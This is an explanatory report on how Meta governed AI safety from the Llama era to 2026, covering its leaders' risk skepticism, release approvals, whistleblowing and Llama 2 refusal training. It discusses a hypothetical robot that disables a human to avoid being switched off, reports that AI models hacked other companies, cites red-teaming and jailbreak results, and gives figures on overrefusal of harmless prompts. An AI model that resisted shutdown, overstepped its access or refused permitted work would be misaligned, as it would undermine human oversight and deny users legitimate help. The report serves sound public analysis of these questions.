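# Safety practice at Meta's AI labs under leaders skeptical of AI risk

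## Meta's AI leaders and their case against AI risk

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the few companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. From 2023 to 2025, its main models were the Llama family of large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Meta released Llama with open weights, meaning that it published the models' learned parameters. Anyone could run and alter a copy, and Meta could not recall it. The Muse models followed in 2026. Meta at first kept their weights private and offered the models through its own products.

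Safety practice at an AI lab includes training models to refuse dangerous requests, testing them before release, and deciding who may stop a launch. Meta is unusual among the leading labs. It started as a social network, whereas the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said their purpose was to make advanced AI safe. Meta's best-known AI scientist also spent years arguing that loss of control, a danger other labs plan for, barely deserves planning. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. AI risk skeptics think that AI escaping human control and causing catastrophe is implausible, or too remote to guide present work, though they may still worry a good deal about other harms.

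### The labs and who ran them

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined the company in 2013 to create its research division, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research). He directed FAIR until 2018 and then became Chief AI Scientist, as he told the US Senate's intelligence committee in the *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023). In that role he set research directions and advised the company on strategy. Joelle Pineau ran FAIR through the main Llama releases and left in May 2025.

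FAIR released the first Llama in February 2023. That month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set up a separate product group for generative AI under Ahmad Al-Dahle. The group took over Llama, and it absorbed most of the Responsible AI team when Meta broke that team up later in the year.

Meta created the third unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in mid-2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had decided to pursue superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, and paid $14.3 billion in a deal with the data company Scale AI that brought in its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the work. Wang became Chief AI Officer and head of the new unit, which took in both FAIR and the product teams.

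Zuckerberg oversaw all three units and controls Meta as its founder. In August 2026, he wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the chief executives of all frontier labs have "extensive authority over model releases". He added that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker, and announced that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. His statement suggests that release decisions had been largely his until then.

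### LeCun's argument

LeCun argues first from the limits of present AI systems. He told senators in 2023 that language models have limited abilities to reason, and that their fluency makes them seem closer to human intelligence than they are. No domestic robot could match the ease with which a child learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher. At his start-up, he wants to build AI with the abilities he thinks are missing, so that it understands the physical world, keeps a lasting memory, reasons and can "plan complex action sequences" (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to leave Meta*, 2025). He saw no clear path to autonomous machines of that kind, so he thought it was pointless to worry in detail about controlling them, which he compared in 2019 to arguing about the sex of angels.

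Bengio answers by pointing to the speed of AI progress. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) reminded a Senate forum, less than three months after LeCun's testimony, that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. A gap in ability is little comfort if it closes within a few years, and the gap in reasoning has closed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, that he had made with the company's Claude model. The announcement prompted *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The proof does not settle LeCun's separate doubts about whether language models grasp the physical world.

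He also holds that even a very intelligent machine would not want to rule. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. In their view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve that way, so they have no such instinct unless someone builds it in, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. To show that dominance does not follow from intelligence, they noted that orangutans are clever and largely solitary, and that female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. The males of both species fight over mates, which they said points to testosterone rather than intelligence.

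The article set off a long public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay switched on and gather power, because both help it reach the goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated it with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A nearby human will switch the robot off with probability *p* unless the robot presses a button that disables the human. Pressing the button raises the robot's chance of delivering the coffee from 1 − *p* to 1. So for any *p* above zero, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even if it has no fear, hatred or survival instinct.

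Zador objected that the example leaves out the risks of attacking people, who may retaliate or build "protector robots". A robot strong enough to withstand retaliation would have gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent. Russell is right on the narrow point that a machine without the instinct may still show the behavior. Zador's objection concerns how often the behavior would benefit the machine, which is harder to settle with a toy example.

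LeCun did not contest the arithmetic, but he thought it relevant only in a world of people "smart enough to design super-intelligent machines, yet ridiculously stupid" about their objectives. His central claim was that safety is ordinary engineering, which engineers do as they build. His examples were manufacturers, who fit brakes because cars without them would kill people, and designers, who fixed early jetliners that lost wings and early cars that lacked seat belts. He expected AI builders to write safeguards into a machine's objective and keep a way to add more when it misbehaved. If that failed, he argued, a second machine built solely to neutralize the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones. He also expected machines to be easier to govern than people or corporations, since their makers can rewrite their objectives directly.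 According to The Decoder, his own research aimed at an architecture steered by objectives and guardrails.

Both sides used Facebook itself as an example. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximizing clicks, and later time spent in the app, once the harm was clear. Russell took this as proof of his point, because competent people had given the wrong objective to a system that reaches billions and found out only afterwards. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that nobody can list every caveat an objective needs, and that firms have strong incentives to sell a system before they get it right.

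LeCun had suggested that a powerful AI could set the objectives of another, much as a discriminator, a network that learns to judge outputs, guides an image generator. Bengio answered that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that a generator optimized against a fixed judge ends up producing only one kind of output. He thought the dispute came down to tolerance for risk. LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance that people can fix misaligned objectives, but Russell would not when the remaining 0.1% is human extinction. The jetliner comparison is weakest here, because engineers could learn from crashes, whereas Russell worries about a failure that nobody would be able to repair. In 2023, in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell described his field as the search for a way to keep power "forever" over entities more powerful than people.

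LeCun does fear that a few companies will control AI, and he sees open models as the remedy. In his Senate testimony he argued that open release lets many outsiders find and fix flaws, spreads economic opportunity and sets an American industry standard. He also said, "That doesn't mean every model can or should be open sourced." Critics answer that openness spreads responsibility among too many people. An opinion piece in The Hill objected that Meta gives up even the ability to see what people do with the models it releases. Bengio had shared LeCun's worry about concentrated power in 2019, but it also led him to ask how anyone can guarantee that nobody will unleash a dangerous system if one greedy or foolish person can. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would increase the number of people who could unleash it.

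LeCun's fellow laureates now disagree with him about AI risk. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that both signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that Hinton has put the odds at 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion, above 50%. The gap between Hinton's two figures shows how uncertain such estimates are.

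### Zuckerberg's position, 2024 to 2026

Zuckerberg based his case on the benefits of openness rather than on theories of machine intelligence. In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, according to Time, he distinguished unintentional harm from deliberate misuse. He argued that open models would do better on unintentional harm because more people can inspect and improve them. As for misuse, he argued that governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check, as long as everyone had similar models. He also suggested that rivals warned about open models partly because they sell access to closed ones. Critics noted that Llama's license restricts use in ways that true open-source software does not, so "open weights" is the more accurate term.

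A year later he was more guarded. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say what the concerns were. In other remarks that summer, quoted by Tech Edition (2025), he said he expected Meta to remain a leader in open source while continuing "not to open source everything that we do". He described this as no change of policy, though his emphasis had clearly shifted.

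Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, at about 6,500 words, is his fullest statement. His skepticism differs from LeCun's in that he lists keeping human control over superintelligence among the concerns Meta is working on and gives existential risk its own section. He argues that because people hold conflicting values, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, and that the idea of perfecting one is "fundamentally flawed". He thinks safety should come from a balance of power among many agents, each serving its own user and checking the rest. For example, he argues that courts would become less fair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. On this view, the most dangerous course is for a lab to train powerful models and keep them to itself. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said centralization worries him more than "any of the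 specific risks others are talking about". The same week, Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer.

He proposes that Meta keep reducing the biological weapons risk in its models and that governments control physical materials. He would change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for examples is reasonable when the first ones do little harm, but the first use of an engineered pathogen may do serious harm.

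Platformer objected that the essay turns safety into a question of who holds power and ignores whether anyone can control the systems. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, raised the same concern based on recent events. Fortune (2026) noted that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times, and Aguirre asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable. A balance among agents protects people only if the agents do what their users want. Zuckerberg argues that billions of people will not adopt agents they distrust, so mass adoption would show that developers had solved alignment (making an AI's goals match people's). But adoption would show only that users were content with the behavior they could see.

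His own figures weaken his argument about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system works on making itself better. He grants that such a system might draw 100 times more intelligence from each gigawatt of power and so outweigh everyone else combined. His remedy is to commit the significant majority of computing power to people's own goals. But if a lab gave self-improvement only a tenth of its machines, a hundredfold gain would let that tenth do about 11 times as much work as the other nine tenths. The remedy works only if the lab quickly passes the gains on to the machines that serve people.

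### How far the label "led by skeptics" fits

LeCun was the public face of AI at Meta, but he had less power there than that role might suggest. He told the Senate in 2023, "My work at Meta does not involve developing products or policies." He advised on strategy, and his enthusiasm for open models matched what the company did, but advising did not give him a veto over releases. He told staff on November 19, 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He was therefore at Meta for the Llama releases but left before the first Muse model.

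Wang, who has run Meta's AI work since mid-2025, is not skeptical of AI risk. In March 2025, three months before he joined Meta, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The paper treats advanced AI as a national security danger comparable to nuclear weapons and counts loss of control among the threats. It argues that states should deter one another from reckless bids for superintelligence, by sabotage if necessary. It also argues that they should keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, an aim that is hard to reconcile with publishing model weights.

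He went further in November 2026, after Alpöge's announcement. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He called it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. After a public outcry, he cited Meta's months-long delay of a Muse launch and Zuckerberg's call for all labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people.

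Wang also wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) presented this line alongside similar words from OpenAI's Sam Altman and a view common among some Anthropic employees, that people should in many cases pass authority to superintelligent systems. A handover is chosen, unlike loss of control, and Wang expressed alarm about both. His posts are good evidence of what he believes, or wants the public to think he believes, but much weaker evidence of his staff's daily work.

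Meta's chief scientist until the end of 2025 was skeptical of AI risk, but the man who has built its models since then is not. Zuckerberg, who has been in charge throughout, is harder to classify because he accepts that people could lose control of AI but trusts competition to prevent it.

### What the skeptical view predicts

LeCun and Zador dismissed the idea of an AI takeover but named weapons, lost jobs and failures in life-critical systems as concerns. If such skepticism shaped Meta's safety work, its labs should have focused on harms already visible and on misuse by people, including abusive content, privacy violations, fraud and help with crimes. That focus would be only weak evidence of the skeptics' influence, because a social media company answers to regulators, advertisers and parents, and would do much of this work whatever its scientists thought about superintelligence.

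A lab whose leaders doubt AI risk would also be expected to publish weights by default, rely on outsiders to find flaws, and require strong evidence of danger before holding a model back. Here too, a second motive makes it harder to tell whether the leaders' views explain open release, since free models can weaken rivals who charge for theirs. Meta retreated to closed release under Wang and partly returned to open weights with Zuckerberg's essay. This timing gives a little evidence that the policy has not simply followed the views of whoever ran the labs.

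If the leaders' skepticism shaped safety practice, Meta should have done little about loss of control. It should have run few tests of whether a model deceives its overseers or resists shutdown, assigned few researchers to the problem, and set no risk threshold that would stop a release on those grounds. This is the most telling prediction because business motives explain such a gap less easily, though a lab behind its rivals might also put the work off to save time. The gap should be widest in the Llama years and should narrow after Wang's arrival, including in the risk framework Meta revised in 2026.

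## Safety teams and who can stop a release

A safety team can hold up a launch by persuading the people who built the product or by withholding a required approval. Until 2025, Meta's specialists in the harms of AI mostly had to rely on persuasion. The reviewers who could withhold approval worked on the company's apps, checking for threats to privacy, risks to children and harmful content. The 2026 version of Meta's rules for frontier models names the officers who approve a release, and the senior officer also runs the lab that builds the models.

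### The advisory teams, 2018 to 2023

Margaret Stewart, a Facebook vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product teams "proactively surface and address potential harms to society". It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, who consulted academics, privacy specialists and users about new products. Meta disbanded the team in September 2022. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that most members would get other jobs at Meta, though the company did not promise one to everyone. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals.

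Meta's finances are enough to explain this decision. Two months earlier, the company had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and Zuckerberg had said that teams would shrink. Meta would not release the first Llama for another five months, and the team worked more on social media than on AI models.

The Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019, was meant to understand and prevent harm from the AI that Meta itself developed. Business Insider reported in 2023 that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate its proposals at length with other parts of the company. Layoffs earlier that year had shrunk the team.

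On November 18, 2023, The Information, a technology news site, reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Most members would join the generative AI group, according to The Hindu's *Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team*. Others would go to the AI infrastructure unit, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

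Critics saw a loss of independence. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* compared the decision with cuts to similar teams at Microsoft and X, and said it "should have alarm bells ringing". A safety specialist who reports to a product manager may find it hard to object to that manager's launch. But specialists who sit with the developers can change a model while it is still in training, which an outside team can rarely do. And if Business Insider was right that the old team had little autonomy, the decision removed little independence.

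Knowing what the transferred staff did next would help to settle this, but there is little evidence. Less than three weeks after the news broke, the generative AI group published Llama Guard, a separate model that labels prompts and answers safe or unsafe. Work on it must have started before the reorganization, so the group already had people doing safety work, and Llama Guard doesn't show what the newcomers did. They may have strengthened that work or gradually moved into building products.

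### Automated reviews of product risk, 2025

Unlike the advisory teams, Meta's product reviewers could block a release. Before 2025, an update to Facebook or Instagram could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. This power came partly from Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that privacy reviews had been compulsory since that agreement.

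Internal documents that NPR obtained in May 2025 described a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met these requirements before it launches. People still review a project if it involves new risks or if the team wants more feedback. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, so European users might notice less change.

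Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic and thought a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI in its reviews, provided people check the results.

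Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing them, and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, that software applies them, and that a person handles anything the rules don't cover. But he confirmed that the process included a questionnaire and an instant decision. AI governance was among the first areas where it would be used.

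Sherman's description makes the plan look more reasonable than the 90% figure alone suggests. Software that applies a written rule to every project may be more reliable than reviewers who have to remember it. The weak point is the questionnaire, because a rule about a danger can apply only if the product team recognizes the danger and reports it. Teams are most likely to miss dangers in new AI products. An audit may catch the mistake, but only after the product has reached users.

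In October 2025 Meta cut staff from its risk organization. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100, drawing on a memo that Business Insider obtained. In the memo, Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that with better automation "we don't need as many roles". He called the changes a "natural next step", according to People Matters, and repeated that human judgment would remain critical for novel and complex issues.

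Earlier in the year, Meta had told IAPP that its plans had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. That is hard to accept at face value, because Protti attributed the cuts to the move away from manual reviews. However, the cuts do not prove that fewer experts now judge the difficult cases. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* listed program managers and shared services among the affected teams, and some of those jobs may have been administrative.

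Meta Superintelligence Labs cut about 600 people the same week (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). That cut was much larger, but it fell on the AI division generally, so it is weak evidence about safety staff.

### Safety researchers inside the lab

By 2026, Meta's staff working on the dangers of frontier models were in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that trains those models. The best outside account of these teams is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine AI companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Meta told the institute that it had one team for preparedness, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment, and another for AI security. When asked how many technical staff worked on safety research, Meta gave no number, and neither did OpenAI or Anthropic.

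The teams seem to have been growing. In May 2026 Meta advertised for a manager to build safety frameworks and oversee risk assessments within the lab (*Program Manager, MSL Safety & Preparedness*, 2026). In June it hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI security company Virtue AI, along with some of their staff. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) linked the hires to Meta's wish to make AI agents more secure. Protecting agents from attackers is useful, but it is a different problem from preventing agents from pursuing goals of their own.

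Some staff do work on that other problem. Felix Binder, a researcher on the lab's alignment team, offers to mentor newcomers through MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. He hopes to shape a model's values and identity early in training, so that they survive the heavy reinforcement learning later on. LeCun expected engineers to write safeguards into a machine's objective as they built it, but Binder's project is based on the concern that training can change what a model values. The Future of Life Institute found no formal mentorship program at Meta, although it credited rival labs for their groups at MATS. Either Meta's group began after the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, or the institute missed it.

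Published research is a rough measure of effort over a longer period. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled a list of each lab's safety publications up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The list covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse of AI or AI with the wrong goals. It includes methods for studying a model's internal workings and tests for dangerous abilities, but excludes papers on factual errors and the reports that accompany new models.

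| Period | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 |

Alibaba had four publications on the list, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had none. The count gives minor and major papers equal weight and leaves out unpublished research. It also excludes most work on fairness or abusive content, where one might expect a social media company to do more. Even so, Anthropic published about five times as much as Meta, and the counting method is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

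The low total is what one would expect from a lab whose leaders thought extreme risks were remote, but the timing fits that explanation less well. Meta published the most items in 2024, when LeCun was still chief scientist, and only one in 2025, the year Wang arrived. It published three in early 2026, a faster pace than in any earlier year, but three items are too few to establish a trend.

### How Meta approves a model in 2026

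Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, sets out how the company decides whether to release a frontier model. Staff first predict what the model will be able to do, compare it with similar models and work out how it might contribute to a catastrophe. They then test it, usually in a version without safeguards, to learn how dangerous it could be.

The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments and writes up the results. The Director and the Chief AI Officer, Wang, use these results to assign the model a risk level, which determines the security and safeguards it needs. Once the safeguards are in place, staff estimate the risk that remains. The relevant research or product teams review this estimate, joined "as needed" by a group from several disciplines. The Chief AI Officer or the Director can then ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve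 the release.

The framework is inconsistent about that last step. One passage allows either officer to approve a model, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for release. Neither passage requires the Director's consent. The Director could send a model back for more work, but the framework does not prevent the Chief AI Officer from approving it anyway.

The Director has more leverage at the earlier stage, because both officers assign the risk level. A Director who insisted on a high rating could oblige the lab to add safeguards and show that they work. The framework has no procedure for a disagreement between the two officers. The Director might still prevail, but would be arguing with the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director and is responsible for providing the Director's staff, money and computing power.

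Wang also judges the safety of models whose success will shape his own reputation. He took direct charge of TBD Lab, the group that develops Meta's language models, when the company reorganized its superintelligence lab in August 2025, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. His public concern about superintelligence may make him a careful judge, but a successor who shared LeCun's views would have the same authority.

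### Whether anyone can overrule the Chief AI Officer

Zuckerberg can stop a release. He is Wang's superior, and his own account of chief executives' authority over releases leaves little doubt about this. Meta held back a Muse launch for months, which shows that its leaders are willing to delay a model, but not that anyone below them could have forced them to.

Meta also requires a company-wide risk review of every new launch, to show that the product team has dealt with the risks. The framework does not name anyone who could use this review to block a launch over the Chief AI Officer's objection. If it is the same review that Meta began to automate in 2025, the product team may often answer the review's questions itself. A separate governance team periodically examines the company's risk management, which could reveal recurring problems but would probably come too late to stop a particular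 release.

The April framework gives Meta's board of directors general oversight of whether products comply with the rules. The Future of Life Institute objected that the framework gave the board no stated power over releases, and found no provision for an internal or external audit. At OpenAI, a committee of the board can reverse a release decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision, and the institute could not tell whether the board or the company's independent trust may veto it. Anthropic plans to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it has followed its procedures.

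The board reviews that Zuckerberg announced in August 2026 partly answer this objection, since a model that fails a review should not be released. The directors probably could not enforce that against Zuckerberg, because he chairs the board and controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect it. They could more easily restrain Wang, provided they hear about a problem in time and someone other than Wang can explain it to them. The Director of Alignment and Risk would be the obvious person to do so, but the April framework does not give the Director a way to report directly to the board.

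Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta could face a similar order. It would work much better against a closed release than against open weights, which Meta cannot recall.

### Whistleblowing

Employees who cannot stop a release can still report concerns about it. Meta has a general whistleblower policy, which is available to staff and summarized publicly in its code of conduct. In the April framework, Meta said it was developing further rules for reports that it had broken the framework or that its AI posed a catastrophic danger. Employees will be able to report confidentially or anonymously, and Meta will tell them what it has done about the report. It promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports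 in good faith.

These promises closely follow SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the law requires developers to provide an anonymous channel and monthly updates, and protects covered employees who tell the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Meta uses the same phrase in its framework. The new rules benefit employees, but Meta may have adopted them more because of the law than because of any change of mind.

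One weakness of the reporting process is that every report will ultimately reach the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If an employee believed that Wang had approved an unsafe model, he would be among the people receiving the complaint. Anonymity helps only if the details do not identify the sender, which is hard to ensure in a small team. Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem by sending complaints about the officer in charge of its safety policy to at least one board member.

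The institute scored each company's whistleblower policy against 29 criteria, drawn largely from international standards. Meta received 4.7 out of 10 overall, a little below OpenAI (5.4), Google (5.6) and Anthropic (5.7). It did well on protecting people who report breaches of safety commitments, and it was the only company to earn any points for training staff to use the reporting system. It scored zero for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent reports about safety. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so Meta may have scored zero on some criteria because outsiders cannot read its full policy.

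The experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute thought that Meta's conduct undermined its policy. They pointed to the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote the critical memoir *Careless People*. Meta argued that the book violated a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. In 2026 her lawyer said that he could not promote the book either. The institute also noted that the US National Labor Relations Board had found earlier confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses at Meta unlawfully broad.

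Wynn-Williams's case is likely to affect whether others speak out, although she worked on public policy and Meta was not punishing a report about AI safety when it responded to her book. A researcher who loses an argument about a release can complain internally or go to the authorities with some legal protection. One who wants to warn the public after leaving has to consider what happened to Wynn-Williams, and has no clear assurance from Meta that it would treat a warning about AI differently.

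## Safety training of the Llama models and the effect of publishing weights

A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so any protection against misuse has to be in the model at release. For the Llama models, most of that protection came from safety training, further training that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Meta put a lot of work into safety training from Llama 2 onward. It worked well when people used the models as published, but was much less effective against people who retrained them.

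### The first Llama and the senators' letter

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers it had approved. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. In a letter dated June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a US Senate subcommittee for privacy and technology, asked Zuckerberg how Meta had assessed the risk of the release.

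The senators wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" and should have known the model would spread. They also complained that Llama did almost anything people asked. When asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and Llama complied. The comparison is a little unfair, since ChatGPT was a finished product and Llama was a raw research model, but the senators were objecting to Meta releasing it in that state.

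The senators accepted that a larger community can find and fix flaws in open models, and that without open models a few companies might dominate the field. But they worried that criminals can keep using a published model, whereas a company can update a centralized one when people abuse it. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an interface it controlled. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". It also reported experts' fears that the letter threatened open-source AI in general.

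The following month Meta released Llama 2 much more widely, for commercial use as well as research. This time it did extensive safety work first.

### How Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse

Meta released Llama 2 as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as Llama 2-Chat, which was trained further to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous ones. *Llama 2* (2023) describes this further training in detail.

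Meta deliberately left hateful text in the data used to train both versions. An automatic classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. Meta argued that a model trained on such text is better at detecting hate speech, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove material about some groups of people. It also found that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training. Safety training therefore had to teach the chat model not to produce hateful text that it was able to write.

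Meta began safety training by having annotators write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, along with the answers the model should give. The prompts covered crime, hateful or self-destructive behavior, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. After only a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, so Meta switched to having people compare answers instead of writing them.

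In this second stage, annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose the better one. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons. It used them to train reward models, which read a prompt and an answer and produce a score. For each pair of answers, training minimized this quantity:

−log σ(*a* − *b* − *m*)

Here *a* is the score of the answer the annotator preferred, *b* is the score of the other answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* is larger when the annotator had a strong preference, which pushes the two scores further apart. The resulting safety model gave the preferred answer the higher score in 94% of the pairs where annotators thought one answer significantly better, but in only 55% of the pairs they found nearly equal.

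Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims conflict. For example, an answer explaining how people set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

During training, a simple rule decided which score counted:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, the safety score counted.
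- Otherwise the helpfulness score counted.

Under this rule, the Ponzi answer would get a reward of 0.21 if Meta had tagged the prompt and 0.98 if it had not, so a missed tag could lead to a high reward for an answer that the safety model had scored low. On Meta's test set, the cutoff caught only 55% of unsafe answers, though 89% of the answers below it were unsafe.

Meta then rescaled the score and subtracted a penalty, β × *D*, where *D* measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave before this stage. The constant β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Without such a penalty, a model can learn to give strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

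For most of the process, the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the one with the highest score. In the last round, Meta added a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model directly according to the scores. For difficult prompts, Meta also put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of the prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting safer answer without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety model scored it higher than the original.

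### What the training achieved and what it cost

More than 350 people took part in red teaming Llama 2, including employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Meta tracked how many prompts each tester found per hour that drew a violating answer. For the smallest model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Each new version also rejected, on average, 90% of the attacks that had succeeded in earlier rounds. Testers also sought help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but Meta gave no figures for these tests and reported only that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated".

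Meta also had raters judge answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Llama 2-Chat broke the guidelines about as often as, or less often than, the other models tested, including ChatGPT. Meta chose the prompts and wrote the guidelines, and it warned readers to interpret the comparison between companies carefully. On an automatic test for hateful language, the largest model's rate of toxic output fell from 24.6% in the base version to 0.01% in the chat version.

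*HarmBench* (2024), an outside study that tested many models against many automated attacks, found Llama 2-Chat the most robust against a large share of the attacks. This is good evidence that Meta's safety training was serious work by the standards of the time, whatever the company's leaders thought about superintelligence.

Safety training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. Meta wrote 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", which is a sweet. As Meta added safety data to the training mix, the model's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary prompts the rate stayed around 0.05% or below, so most users would rarely have noticed. Meta acknowledged that its safety tuning sometimes went too far and tried to correct this in the next two generations.

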